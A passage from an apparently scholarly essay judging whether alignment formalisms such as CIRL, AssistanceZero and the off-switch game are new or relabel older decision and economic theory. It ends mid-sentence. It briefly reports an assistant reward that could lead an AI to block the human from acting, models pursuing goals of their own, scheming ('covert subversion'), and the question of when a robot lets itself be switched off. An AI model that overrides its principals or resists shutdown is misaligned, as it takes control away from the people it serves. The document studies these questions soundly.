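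Isolation also has drawbacks. In the comments on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, someone working with ideas from cognitive science wrote that projects had stopped completely because there was no realistic way to reach an audience. Another commenter dismissed a newer vocabulary, which describes language models in terms of personas, as "unfalsifiable just so stories". Someone suggested in reply that this vocabulary had helped guide research on emergent misalignment. Ngo's argument is a good reason to postpone the verdict on a young idea, but until then the idea's defenders can't claim that it is new.

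### The value of equivalent reformulations

A theory that is equivalent to an older one may still have been worth developing. In his 1965 Nobel lecture, Feynman argued that equivalent theories make the same predictions but are "not psychologically identical" for someone trying to go beyond them, because they suggest different modifications. His version of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact, was equivalent to the standard one but made calculations much faster. When he applied his methods to a related theory, he worked out in one evening a more general form of a result that had taken another physicist six months.

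Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, gives an account that depends less on psychology. He argues that a reformulation matters if it changes what people need to know in order to present an explanation. His main example is the difference between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which a planet orbiting a star can illustrate. Let m be the planet's mass, r its distance from the star, θ its angle around the star, and V its potential energy. A dot means a rate of change. The two formulations start from these expressions:

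L = ½m(ṙ² + r²θ̇²) − V(r)

H = p_r²/(2m) + p_θ²/(2mr²) + V(r)

Here p_r is the planet's momentum toward or away from the star, and p_θ is its angular momentum. Both formulations give the same orbits. But angular momentum stays constant, so someone using H can replace p_θ with a number and solve a problem about distance alone. Someone using L still has to deal with θ̇, which varies because the planet moves around the star faster when it is closer.

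Hunt doesn't count trivial changes as reformulations, such as writing V for 5 everywhere or switching from right-handed to left-handed coordinates, though he admits the line is hard to draw precisely. In his dissertation, *Symmetry and Reformulation*, he gives Arabic and Roman numerals as an example of a real reformulation. Replacing one digit with another symbol doesn't change how long multiplication works, but Roman numerals have no columns of units, tens and hundreds to multiply one at a time.

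Hunt's main opponent is Kareem Khalifa, who holds that an account of scientific explanation already covers everything philosophically important about understanding why something happens. On this view, equivalent formulations give the same explanation, and people who switch between them learn only about the concepts used to present it. Hunt replies that nobody can grasp an explanation without concepts, so changing the concepts in a nontrivial way also changes how people understand the phenomenon.

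The reviewer can leave this dispute open, because it is about understanding and neither side claims that a reformulation adds content. Hunt's criterion is still useful because it requires defenders to name something that people no longer need to know. Feynman's argument is harder to test, because anyone can say that a relabeling might inspire somebody one day. Feynman felt "a kind of regret" about the enormous effort that had ended in re-expressing what physicists already knew. He also thought that someone who learns an unusual formulation will probably not find new laws with it, though it will make some known problems clearer.

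A verdict of "reformulation" is not a reason to stop using a theory. *How should novelty be valued in science?* argues that overvaluing novelty could slow scientific progress, and recommends emphasizing predictive power instead.

### When a match with older work is evidence

A match with older work can also make a theory more credible, if two groups reached the same idea separately. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that scientists have independently made similar discoveries in thousands of recorded cases. He argued that such repetitions help confirm that a discovery is true, though scientists hate to learn that their work is "only" a rediscovery. Repetitions also give a discovery another chance to be noticed, since scientists often overlook an idea when it first appears. Merton's own subject was an example, since observers had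 been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery for at least a century and a half but had hardly developed it.

The match confirms the idea only to the extent that the discoveries were independent. Merton noted that scientists who work far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces, and that people have sometimes reached the same error independently. Clancy writes in *How common is independent discovery?* that once an idea is close to existing knowledge, several people are likely to have it at the same time.

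A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much independence matters. Suppose an economist once proposed a definition of agency, and the reviewer thinks there is a 0.3 probability that it is the right one for some purpose. The reviewer then learns that an alignment researcher has proposed an equivalent definition. Assume that a researcher working independently would do this with probability 0.4 if the definition is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is right rises to

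(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 0.77.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the researcher absorbed the definition from a textbook or a colleague, and would in that case propose it with probability 0.9 whether or not it is right. The probability of a match is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 if the definition is right, and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475 if it is wrong. The result is

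(0.3 × 0.65) / (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.475) = 0.195 / 0.5275 ≈ 0.37.

An even chance of borrowing therefore removes most of the support. A misleading assumption shared by both fields can have a similar effect, even if the researcher certainly did not borrow the definition. If the assumption raises the probability of a wrong match from 0.05 to 0.3, the result is 0.12 / 0.33 ≈ 0.36.

Alignment researchers deliberately borrow ideas from other fields, so a reviewer should not assume that two similar theories were developed independently without evidence such as dates, citations or the researchers' own accounts. For example, the developers of causal scrubbing already knew the work on causal abstraction well, so the resemblance between the two methods does little to confirm either. Independent discovery is most valuable as evidence for definitions and informal arguments. It adds little confidence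 in a theorem whose proof others have checked.

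## Assistance games and partially observable decision problems

In an assistance game, a person and a machine work toward a goal that only the person knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined these games under the name CIRL and proposed them as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. A critic could easily call this relabeling, because the paper's first theorem converts every such game into a partially observable decision problem, a type of problem researchers had studied since at least 1971.

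### The older models

Suppose a robot helps someone cook. If it can see everything on the counter and knows which dish she wants, it faces a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step it sees the state of the world and chooses an action. The state and the action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state.

If the robot doesn't know which dish the person wants, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. The robot therefore keeps a belief, which gives a probability to each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose it initially gives soup and a sandwich equal probability. It expects someone who wants soup to pick up a tomato first with probability 0.5, and someone who wants a sandwich to do so with probability 0.1. If the person picks up a tomato first, the probability of soup rises to 0.25/(0.25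 + 0.05), or about 0.83.

A decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) has several actors who share one reward but make different observations and can't simply pool them. Each must plan for everything the others might have seen. General algorithms for these problems take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from someone's behavior instead of computing behavior from a reward. It usually assumes that the behavior is optimal or close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using IRL for alignment. The first is that a robot that sees a person seek coffee every morning would learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to bring her coffee. They consider this easy to fix. The second is that IRL treats the robot as a passive observer of efficient behavior, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach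 the robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are.

### The game and the case against it

A CIRL game consists of:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each of the two players, the human H and the robot R;
- the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on which θ in Θ is the true one;
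- a prior over the first state and θ, and a discount factor γ for later rewards.

At the start, only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. An optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ).

Part of this had appeared in earlier work on software assistants. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, a 2007 conference paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, described an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the user's goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, by Fern and Tadepalli (2010), called such problems hidden-goal MDPs. The fullest version is a 2014 journal article by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues that reused the 2007 title. In their model, the assistant sees the world and the user's actions but not her goal, takes turns with her, and tries to maximize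 reward from her point of view.

In the 2014 article, Fern and colleagues went beyond a definition and proved that finding the best assistance is PSPACE-complete, and so as hard as solving POMDPs in general, even when actions have deterministic effects. They also found an easier class of problems, in which the assistant earns a bonus of 1 each time it correctly guesses a useful action. In this class, an assistant that looks only one step ahead earns on average at most H fewer bonuses than one that knows the goal, where H is the entropy of the goal distribution in bits. For 1,024 equally likely goals, H is 10. They also tested assistants with people in two games and in finding folders on a computer.

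Some referees of the CIRL paper at the machine learning conference NIPS also had doubts. The conference's review page, NIPS's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains four reports. One referee liked the unifying framework but called the theoretical results "quite straightforward". Another called the overall contribution "doubtful" in both technical quality and novelty, and thought the proof of the first theorem was either wrong or unclear. A third found the model novel but the theory not particularly deep, and a fourth thought the work seemed novel but wanted a test on real data.

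Comparing CIRL with the POMDP can't settle whether CIRL extends an earlier theory or only renames it, since a POMDP can express almost any problem of acting on incomplete information. The hidden-goal MDP is a much closer comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite it and call it a special case of CIRL in which θ stands for a goal state. That description is too narrow, because Fern and colleagues let the goal affect rewards in any way. Their model is also broader in one respect, since it allows for a person who acts badly. The important difference, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out, is that a hidden-goal MDP treats the human's policy as a fixed part of the environment, whereas in a CIRL game her policy is one of the things to be chosen.

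### Paperclips and staples

A small game from the CIRL paper shows how much this difference matters. A human wants office supplies, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. The robot's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

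If she ignores the robot's learning and maximizes only the value of her own items, she makes two staples when θ is below ½ and two paperclips when it is above. The robot then makes 90 of the same item. Each of the 92 items is worth the larger of θ and 1 − θ, which averages ¾, so the total averages 92 × ¾ = 69.00.

This works badly when she is almost indifferent. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she makes two staples. The robot can tell only that θ is below ½, so it acts on the average of the remaining values, ¼, and makes 90 staples. All 92 staples are worth 92 × 0.51 = 46.92 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, and the total would have been worth 51. She would have lost 0.02 on the items she made herself and gained 4.10 on the robot's.

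She should therefore make one of each whenever 51 is more than 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ, which means for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. The average total becomes

51 × 10/92 + 92 × (1 − (51/92)²) = 5.54 + 63.73 = 69.27.

The average gain is small, but it is most of the possible gain. Even if the robot knew θ from the start, the average would be only 69.28.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this game to prove that expert behavior is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects an expert. An expert makes one of each only if θ is exactly ½, so a robot that expects an expert already responds to one of each by making 50 of each. The human can use this response to teach the robot without it knowing that she is teaching.

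In a hidden-goal MDP, the human's policy is an input. The best robot gets 69.00 on average if the modeler enters the expert's policy, and 69.27 if the modeler enters the policy with cutoffs at 41/92 and 51/92. The older definition requires a finite list of goals, but a fine grid of values for θ would give almost the same averages. The older model can therefore describe the human who teaches, but only after someone has worked out her policy. It does not compare human policies, so it gives the modeler no reason to enter one instead of the other.

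The fixed policy also restricts how she can teach over several steps, because in Fern and colleagues' basic model it depends only on the current state and her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal pair of policies needs only the current state and the robot's belief, plus θ for the human's policy. For example, a person with two buttons and four possible goals can identify her goal to the robot in two presses, but only if the second press conveys something the first did not. A memoryless policy can't do this unless the state records that she has already pressed once.

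Fern and colleagues acknowledged that their model assumes the person is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant", and wrote that relaxing this assumption without making the problem intractable "would be interesting". They also mentioned interactive POMDPs, a 2004 framework in which each agent models the other's beliefs, but considered it more complex. So researchers wanted a model of a human who takes the assistant into account before CIRL supplied one. In 2012, also before CIRL, Cakmak and Lopes studied how a teacher should choose examples for a learner that uses IRL. Their teacher aims to reduce the learner's uncertainty, whereas the human in the paperclip game teaches only because it increases the reward she shares with the robot.

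One NIPS referee asked whether the result depends on the two players having different abilities, and in this game it does. If the human could also make 90 of one item or 50 of each, an expert would make 50 of each exactly when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9. The robot should make 50 of each for the same values of θ, so the human would gain nothing by teaching.

But the paper also describes a navigation experiment in which the two have the same abilities, because the human steers the robot herself before it acts alone from a random starting point. An expert goes straight to the most rewarding place and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map, while a teaching demonstration visits both areas with high rewards. In tests with 500 random sets of rewards, the robot learned the rewards more accurately from teaching demonstrations than from expert ones, and then chose better policies.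 These measures did not count any reward the human gave up to teach.

The paperclip game also has multiple solutions, a problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for later. Suppose the robot takes two paperclips as a request for staples, and two staples as a request for paperclips. A human who knows this does best to use the same reversed code, and together they average 68.28. Neither can do better by changing policy alone. If she uses the normal code with this robot, the average falls to 24.80. The figure of 69.27 therefore depends on the two having agreed on a code before she learns θ. A NIPS referee asked for more discussion of multiple solutions.

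### Turning the game into a POMDP

To convert a CIRL game into a POMDP, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied a method that Nayyar and colleagues had published for Dec-POMDPs in 2013. It introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ:

1. The coordinator gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ, and gives the robot a single action.
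2. The human looks up her own θ in the rule and takes the action listed there.
3. The coordinator sees what she did and updates its belief about θ.

The coordinator is a single actor that cannot observe θ, so it faces a POMDP. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. The number of hidden states in the POMDP is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ.

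For most Dec-POMDPs, this method produces far more hidden states, because each actor's private information includes everything it has observed. If an actor makes one of two observations at each step, it has 2²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps, or about a million. In a CIRL game, the only private information is θ, which never changes. Once someone has noticed this, the theorem follows from the 2013 result by routine steps, so it is a corollary by translation, and the referee who called the theory straightforward was partly right.

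The theorem does not show that CIRL games are POMDPs under a new name. Fern and colleagues' hardness proof implies that one can also encode any POMDP as a hidden-goal MDP, so chaining the two conversions would turn every assistance game into a hidden-goal MDP. This would not show that the 2014 article had covered every assistance game, because the final MDP no longer models the original person, who wanted paperclips. The assisted person's actions in the hardness proof only supply randomness and reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological".

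The conversion to a POMDP also has a cost, which Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to remove. The human's rule can assign any of her |A_H| actions to each of the |Θ| possible parameters, so the coordinator chooses among

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

actions at every step. If each player has three actions, that is 3² × 3 = 27 for two possible recipes and 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 for six.

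### Removing the human's rules from the search

The standard way to solve a POMDP exactly is value iteration, which starts from the last step and builds plans backward. A plan for the robot consists of an action now and a further plan for each thing the human might do. Malik and colleagues noticed that once the algorithm has such a plan, it doesn't need to search through rules for the human. She knows θ, so the algorithm can calculate what each of her actions would lead to and assume she takes the best one. For a plan σ with robot action a_R now and further plan v(a_H) after the human's action, the value in state s, which includes θ, is

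α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ × max over a_H of Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) × α_v(a_H)(s′),

where the sum is over next states s′ and T gives their probabilities. This is a modified version of the Bellman update, the step in which value iteration works out the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. The new part is the maximum over the human's actions.

In the paperclip game, one plan for the robot is to make more of whatever the human makes. At θ = 0.49, her three options then lead to totals of 46.92, 51 and 45.08, so she makes one of each. Repeating this for other values of θ gives the cutoffs at 41/92 and 51/92. If θ can take 100 values, the coordinator has to consider 3¹⁰⁰ rules for the human, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The robot has only 27 plans, because it can respond to each of her three actions in three ways. Checking all 27 takes 27 × 100 × 3 = 8,100 calculations.

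Malik and colleagues proved that the modified update still finds an optimal policy and that it makes each step of value iteration cheaper by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. They timed it on a cooking task in which each player could prepare one of two ingredients or do nothing:

| Possible recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.071 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.111 s |
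| 4 | 243 | Failed | 0.158 s |
| 5 | 729 | Failed | 0.219 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | Failed | 0.307 s |

With four or more recipes, the standard method used up the computer's 16 GB of memory. With three ingredients, it had not finished after two hours, whereas the modified method took five seconds.

Malik and colleagues showed in 2018 that the exponential computation involved in converting CIRL to a POMDP was avoidable. A defender can therefore no longer cite that computation, as they could have in 2016, to argue that CIRL is more than a POMDP. But the method was new in 2018, so a critic can't count it as part of POMDP theory in 2016. Malik and colleagues also distinguish it from earlier ways of discarding bad strategies in Dec-POMDPs, which do not guarantee both an exponential reduction in computation and an optimal solution.

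The update also works for people who don't always choose the best action, as long as their choices depend on each action's value. In a common model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its value and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If the robot follows the plan above and θ is 0.49, a human with β = 1 makes one of each about 98% of the time, and a human with β = 0.1 does so about 45% of the time.

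A faster method let Malik and colleagues see how optimal pairs behave in larger games. In one example, a sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. If the human acts as IRL assumes, she picks at random among the ingredients her dish requires. If she starts with bread, the probability that she wants a sandwich rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. In the optimal pair, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would be pointless if she were alone, but here the robot can infer from it which dish to make. The optimal pairs always completed the right recipe, while the IRL pairs failed up to half the time.

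The advantage depends on people teaching in this way. In simulations with four recipes, the players succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human taught, about 70% when she acted rationally without teaching, and about 40% when she was also unreliable. Malik and colleagues found some signs of teaching in a pilot study with real people, which they describe as very preliminary.

CIRL also assumes that the human knows her own reward. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops this assumption. The human repeatedly chooses among options and learns what she likes from the rewards, while the robot sees her choices but not the rewards. The most surprising result is that people who do better alone do not necessarily do better with help. For example, someone who repeats an option after every success and switches after every failure may play poorly by herself, but a robot can infer each outcome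 from her next choice. A hidden-goal MDP with a fixed human policy can also describe her if its hidden state includes her past experience, so the new content is the result about which people are easier to help.

### AssistanceZero returns to a fixed human

The most successful application of assistance games so far is closer to Fern and colleagues' model than to the full game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to help people build houses in a world based on the video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the plan of the house. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The shared reward is 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

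Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They think it failed because it had to learn from a very noisy reward both to predict the goal and to act on its predictions. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. A search like the one AlphaZero used for chess and Go then simulates possible moves.

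| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions by the simulated human |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| Best version of PPO | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |

The best version of PPO needed an altered reward and an extra training signal. The altered reward counted only the assistant's own actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could lead an assistant to stop the human from acting so that it can act in her place.

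In these tests, the human was a fixed model that imitated recorded players. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Shah and colleagues that finding the best assistant for a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a POMDP. This formulation is close to Fern and colleagues' definition of a hidden-goal MDP, which is also a POMDP built from a fixed policy and an unseen goal.

The match is not exact. Laidlaw and colleagues' human models take past events into account, so they can react to the assistant, and an experienced player helped in some of the recorded sessions. The models may therefore capture some of the teaching people do for a human helper. But the algorithm never computes how the human should change her behavior to suit the new assistant. In the paperclip game, it would earn 69.00 with a model based on experts and 69.27 with a model based on people who already taught in the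 best way. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the CIRL paper to justify a human policy that depends only on the state and the goal, but in that paper's result the policy can also depend on the robot's belief.

A fixed model can still be the better choice in practice. Models that assumed the human pursued her reward almost optimally built houses much faster than real players and predicted their actions poorly. Models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants. Participants rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. The resulting assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed.

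The AssistanceZero paper (Laidlaw et al.) says that Fern et al. and Hadfield-Menell et al. introduced assistance games under different names. Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, two of the four people who wrote the CIRL paper, also worked on AssistanceZero, so they now share credit with the older work. But "assistance game" now refers to two different problems, one in which the human's policy is given and one in which it is not.

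### Guarantees for two learners

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives results specific to the second problem. It studies a game that the two players repeat for T rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Her preferences may change between rounds, but they can't depend on how the players have acted. Both players have to learn what to do, so the human's policy can't be a fixed part of the environment.

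Their main step is a different translation. Each policy for the assistant is a set of pairs, one for each human action, and each pair links that action to the assistant's response, such as "if she makes one of each, make 50 of each". The human picks the pair worth most to her. The value of a set is therefore the value of its best pair, and adding another pair helps less when the set is already good. In the paperclip game at θ = 0.49, the pair "one of each, then 50 of each" adds 51 to an empty set, but only 4.08 to a set that already contains "two staples, then 90 staples", which is worth 46.92.

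Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and mathematicians had already developed efficient ways to find nearly optimal sets for them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used one of these methods to bound

(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned),

where 1 − 1/e is about 0.632. Their algorithms keep this quantity to about T^(3/4), or √T if the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of policy. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it. If the best pair earned 0.9 per round, the guarantee would approach 0.57.

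They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Others had already shown that finding the best joint strategy is hard in games with shared payoffs, but the exact limit for assistance games appears to be new.

If one planner controlled both players, the guarantee would follow almost directly from known methods once someone had found the translation. With separate learners, the assistant has to keep up with a human whose policy changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore had the human change policy rarely and the assistant adapt quickly, and proved that the total loss depends on how well each does this. The result has limited practical use so far, because the human has to run a specific algorithm that computes policies for both players. It also covers only a single exchange per round, whereas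 building a house in Minecraft takes hundreds of actions.

### A verdict for each claim

| Claim | Closest earlier work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant should treat the person's goal as a hidden part of the state | Assistant POMDPs, 2007 | Relabeling |
| The human is a second player whose policy the model can improve | Hidden-goal MDPs, 2014, and Dec-POMDPs | Minor extension |
| Every CIRL game converts into a POMDP | The coordinator method, 2013 | Reformulation |
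| Expert behavior is not always the best way to teach | IRL and optimal teaching, as of 2016 | Minor extension |
| The modified Bellman update | POMDP and Dec-POMDP algorithms, as of 2018 | Extension |
| AssistanceZero | Hidden-goal MDPs and AlphaZero | Extension |
| The 2026 guarantees | Submodular maximization and online learning | Extension |

The first verdict applies only to someone who presents the hidden goal itself as CIRL's contribution, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not. The conversion into a POMDP counts as a reformulation because it lets people use existing algorithms to find optimal policy pairs.

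The two minor extensions are the most open to dispute. A Dec-POMDP can express a game in which one actor knows the reward and the other does not, and anyone who wrote down the paperclip game could have solved it with standard methods. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added the question of how a person should act when her assistant is learning from her. So one referee could call the theorems straightforward while another called the model novel, and both could be right. But the referee who doubted that the overall contribution was novel did contradict the one who thought the work seemed novel.

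The three full extensions came after the 2016 paper, so they show that the model led to further results, but not that the paper contained more than the referees saw. AssistanceZero extends Fern and colleagues' model at least as much as it extends CIRL, because it takes the human's policy as given. The modified update and the 2026 guarantees depend on a human who responds to the assistant, so they count as extensions of CIRL.

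A critic could still lower the verdict on treating the human as a second player by finding an earlier model in which one team member knows the shared payoff and acts partly to inform another. The most likely place to find one is the economic theory of teams.

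## Assistance games and principal–agent models

Economists use principal–agent models when interests conflict, as when an employer (the principal) wants effort that an employee (the agent) would rather not make. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams for people who want the same outcome but know different things. Writers on AI usually compare alignment with principal–agent models. Assistance games are closer to the theory of teams, although some of the failures they are supposed to prevent are closer to principal–agent problems.

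### The price of a hidden action

Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 otherwise. Effort costs the agent 1, and the principal sees only whether the project succeeds. If she pays a bonus b for success, a risk-neutral agent (one who cares only about average earnings) makes the effort when

0.8b − 1 ≥ 0.4b,

so the bonus has to be at least 2.5.

If success is worth 10 to the principal, she gains by offering the bonus. She keeps 0.8 × (10 − 2.5) = 6 on average, compared with 0.4 × 10 = 4 if she pays nothing. If success is worth only 4, effort would still raise the total gain from 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2. But the principal would keep only 0.8 × (4 − 2.5) = 1.2 after paying the bonus, less than the 1.6 she keeps without it, so she offers none and the agent makes no effort. The resulting loss of 0.6 in total gain is an agency cost.

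If both parties instead receive the same reward, the value of the project minus the cost of the effort, the agent compares 2.2 with effort to 1.6 without it. It therefore makes the effort without any bonus, even if nobody is watching.

An agent can share the principal's reward and still not know what she wants. Suppose a robot can work on either of two projects, and only one of them is worth 10 to the principal. If it has to guess which, it earns 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 on average instead of 8 − 1 = 7. A bonus would not help, because the robot is already doing its best. Telling it which project she values would add 4.

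### Why team theory is the closer ancestor

| Model | Who has private information | Do interests conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden action | The agent, about what it did | Yes |
| Hidden type | The agent, about its abilities or aims | Yes |
| Team | Each member, about different things | No |
| Assistance game | The human, about the reward | No |

An assistance game is a team problem with two members, one of whom knows the payoff. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite research on team decisions, starting with a 1962 paper by Radner, as related work.

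The two economic theories also differ on whether more information can do harm. In a team, the best achievable payoff never falls when a member learns more, because the members can agree to ignore the new information. When interests conflict, the payoff can fall. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a 1997 model by Aghion and Tirole in which an agent has less reason to investigate its options if the principal knows enough to overrule it. The principal may therefore gain by staying uninformed, which never happens in an assistance game with optimal players.

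The general model of an informed player who accepts a penalty to inform a partner is older than CIRL. In a control theory problem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968, one controller knows a quantity exactly and is penalized for changing it. A second controller gets a noisy measurement of the result and can change it without penalty. Both want the final quantity to be near zero and the penalty to be low. For some penalties and noise levels, the first controller should move the quantity to one of a few widely spaced values, so that the second can tell which it is. A human who makes one paperclip and one staple to guide a robot is doing something similar.

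### Is alignment a principal–agent problem?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in the CIRL paper that the agents in economists' principal–agent models are people with desires of their own, whereas misalignment in AI arises "entirely from the information asymmetry". If designers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in.

Hadfield-Menell (2021) later used the economists' label himself in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that incomplete or incorrect incentives create an alignment problem between a system and its principals, and he modeled such problems as assistance games. The two positions are compatible because a machine that maximizes a mistaken reward is in conflict with its principal, and an assistance game describes a machine designed to avoid this conflict by treating the reward as unknown.

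*Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that economists would regard alignment as a form of principal–agent problem. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, defines value alignment problems in these terms. They can arise whenever a human delegates a task to an AI agent and either their objectives differ or one has information the other lacks. He accepts that artificial agents have no inherent values, but argues that unequal information can cause problems even when incentives are identical.

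That is true, but the result is a team problem. In the project above, neither hidden effort nor a conflict of interest does harm alone. If the principal can see effort, she can pay 1 for it and keep the rest of the gain, and hidden effort does no harm if the two share a reward. LaCroix's definition covers assistance games only because it extends the term "principal–agent" to problems without a conflict, so it is not evidence that the older models contained them.

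*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) requires both hidden information and conflicting goals. It considers systems in which a supervising language model divides a task among other models. The supervisor can't see everything the others have read or how they reached their answers, and recent experiments suggest that models sometimes pursue goals of their own. Where both conditions hold, principal–agent theory is the natural starting point, and a formal model that assumes a shared reward would leave out the conflict between goals.

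Rauba and colleagues also argue that new terms for AI scheming, such as "covert subversion", rename things already defined in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired outcome. To support this, a critic would have to show that the remedies from mechanism design apply to AI models, as well as the definitions. A bonus works because the principal knows that the agent wants money and what effort costs. A designer who doesn't know what goal a model has acquired doesn't know what to offer it. Whether the new terms only rename old ones is undecided until someone solves this problem.

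### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a more detailed comparison, with the economics and law of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts omit some cases. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 may not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

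"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" matches the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for faulty reward functions. People drafting a contract can't foresee everything, and they leave out terms that would cost too much to write or that no court could verify. Designers of AI systems overlook side effects, economize on engineering, and leave out goals that no known method can teach. Both groups may also leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it when they know more.

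Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A party to a contract may keep quiet about a gap to protect private information, but designers do not bargain with machines over rewards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the lack of a conflict of interest in AI only a "seemingly critical difference" from contracting. They argue that once a machine starts to maximize a mistaken reward, the machine and its designer each do well by their own standard at the other's expense.

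The most useful part of the comparison concerns situations that a contract doesn't cover. A worker paid only to move boxes will still walk around a vase in her path, because the law, custom and her reputation supply an implied term against breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. The comparison proves no theorem, but it is a reformulation because it leads designers to ask what could supply the implied terms for a machine, a question that doesn't arise from thinking about reward functions alone. Seven years later, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still described the implications for language models as underexplored.

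### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to her. She knows U, but the robot doesn't. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let her decide. If she is rational, she stops it whenever U is negative. The robot's gain from deferring to her is

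E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action when it would do harm. Deferring therefore gains 4 in this example. In general, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign.

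A company deciding whether to launch a product would use the same expression to calculate how much to pay for a perfect market survey. Decision theorists call this amount the value of information, and they had long known that it is never negative if the information is free. Replacing "survey result" with "the human's decision" turns their theorem into the main theorem about the off switch, which is therefore a corollary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves describe the reasoning as "exactly analogous". *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) puts the whole game into a standard form, in which a chance move at the start selects U.

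The translation is less complete when the human makes mistakes. A company can ignore a bad survey, but a robot that defers has to accept her decision. If she chooses wrongly with probability ε, deferring is worth

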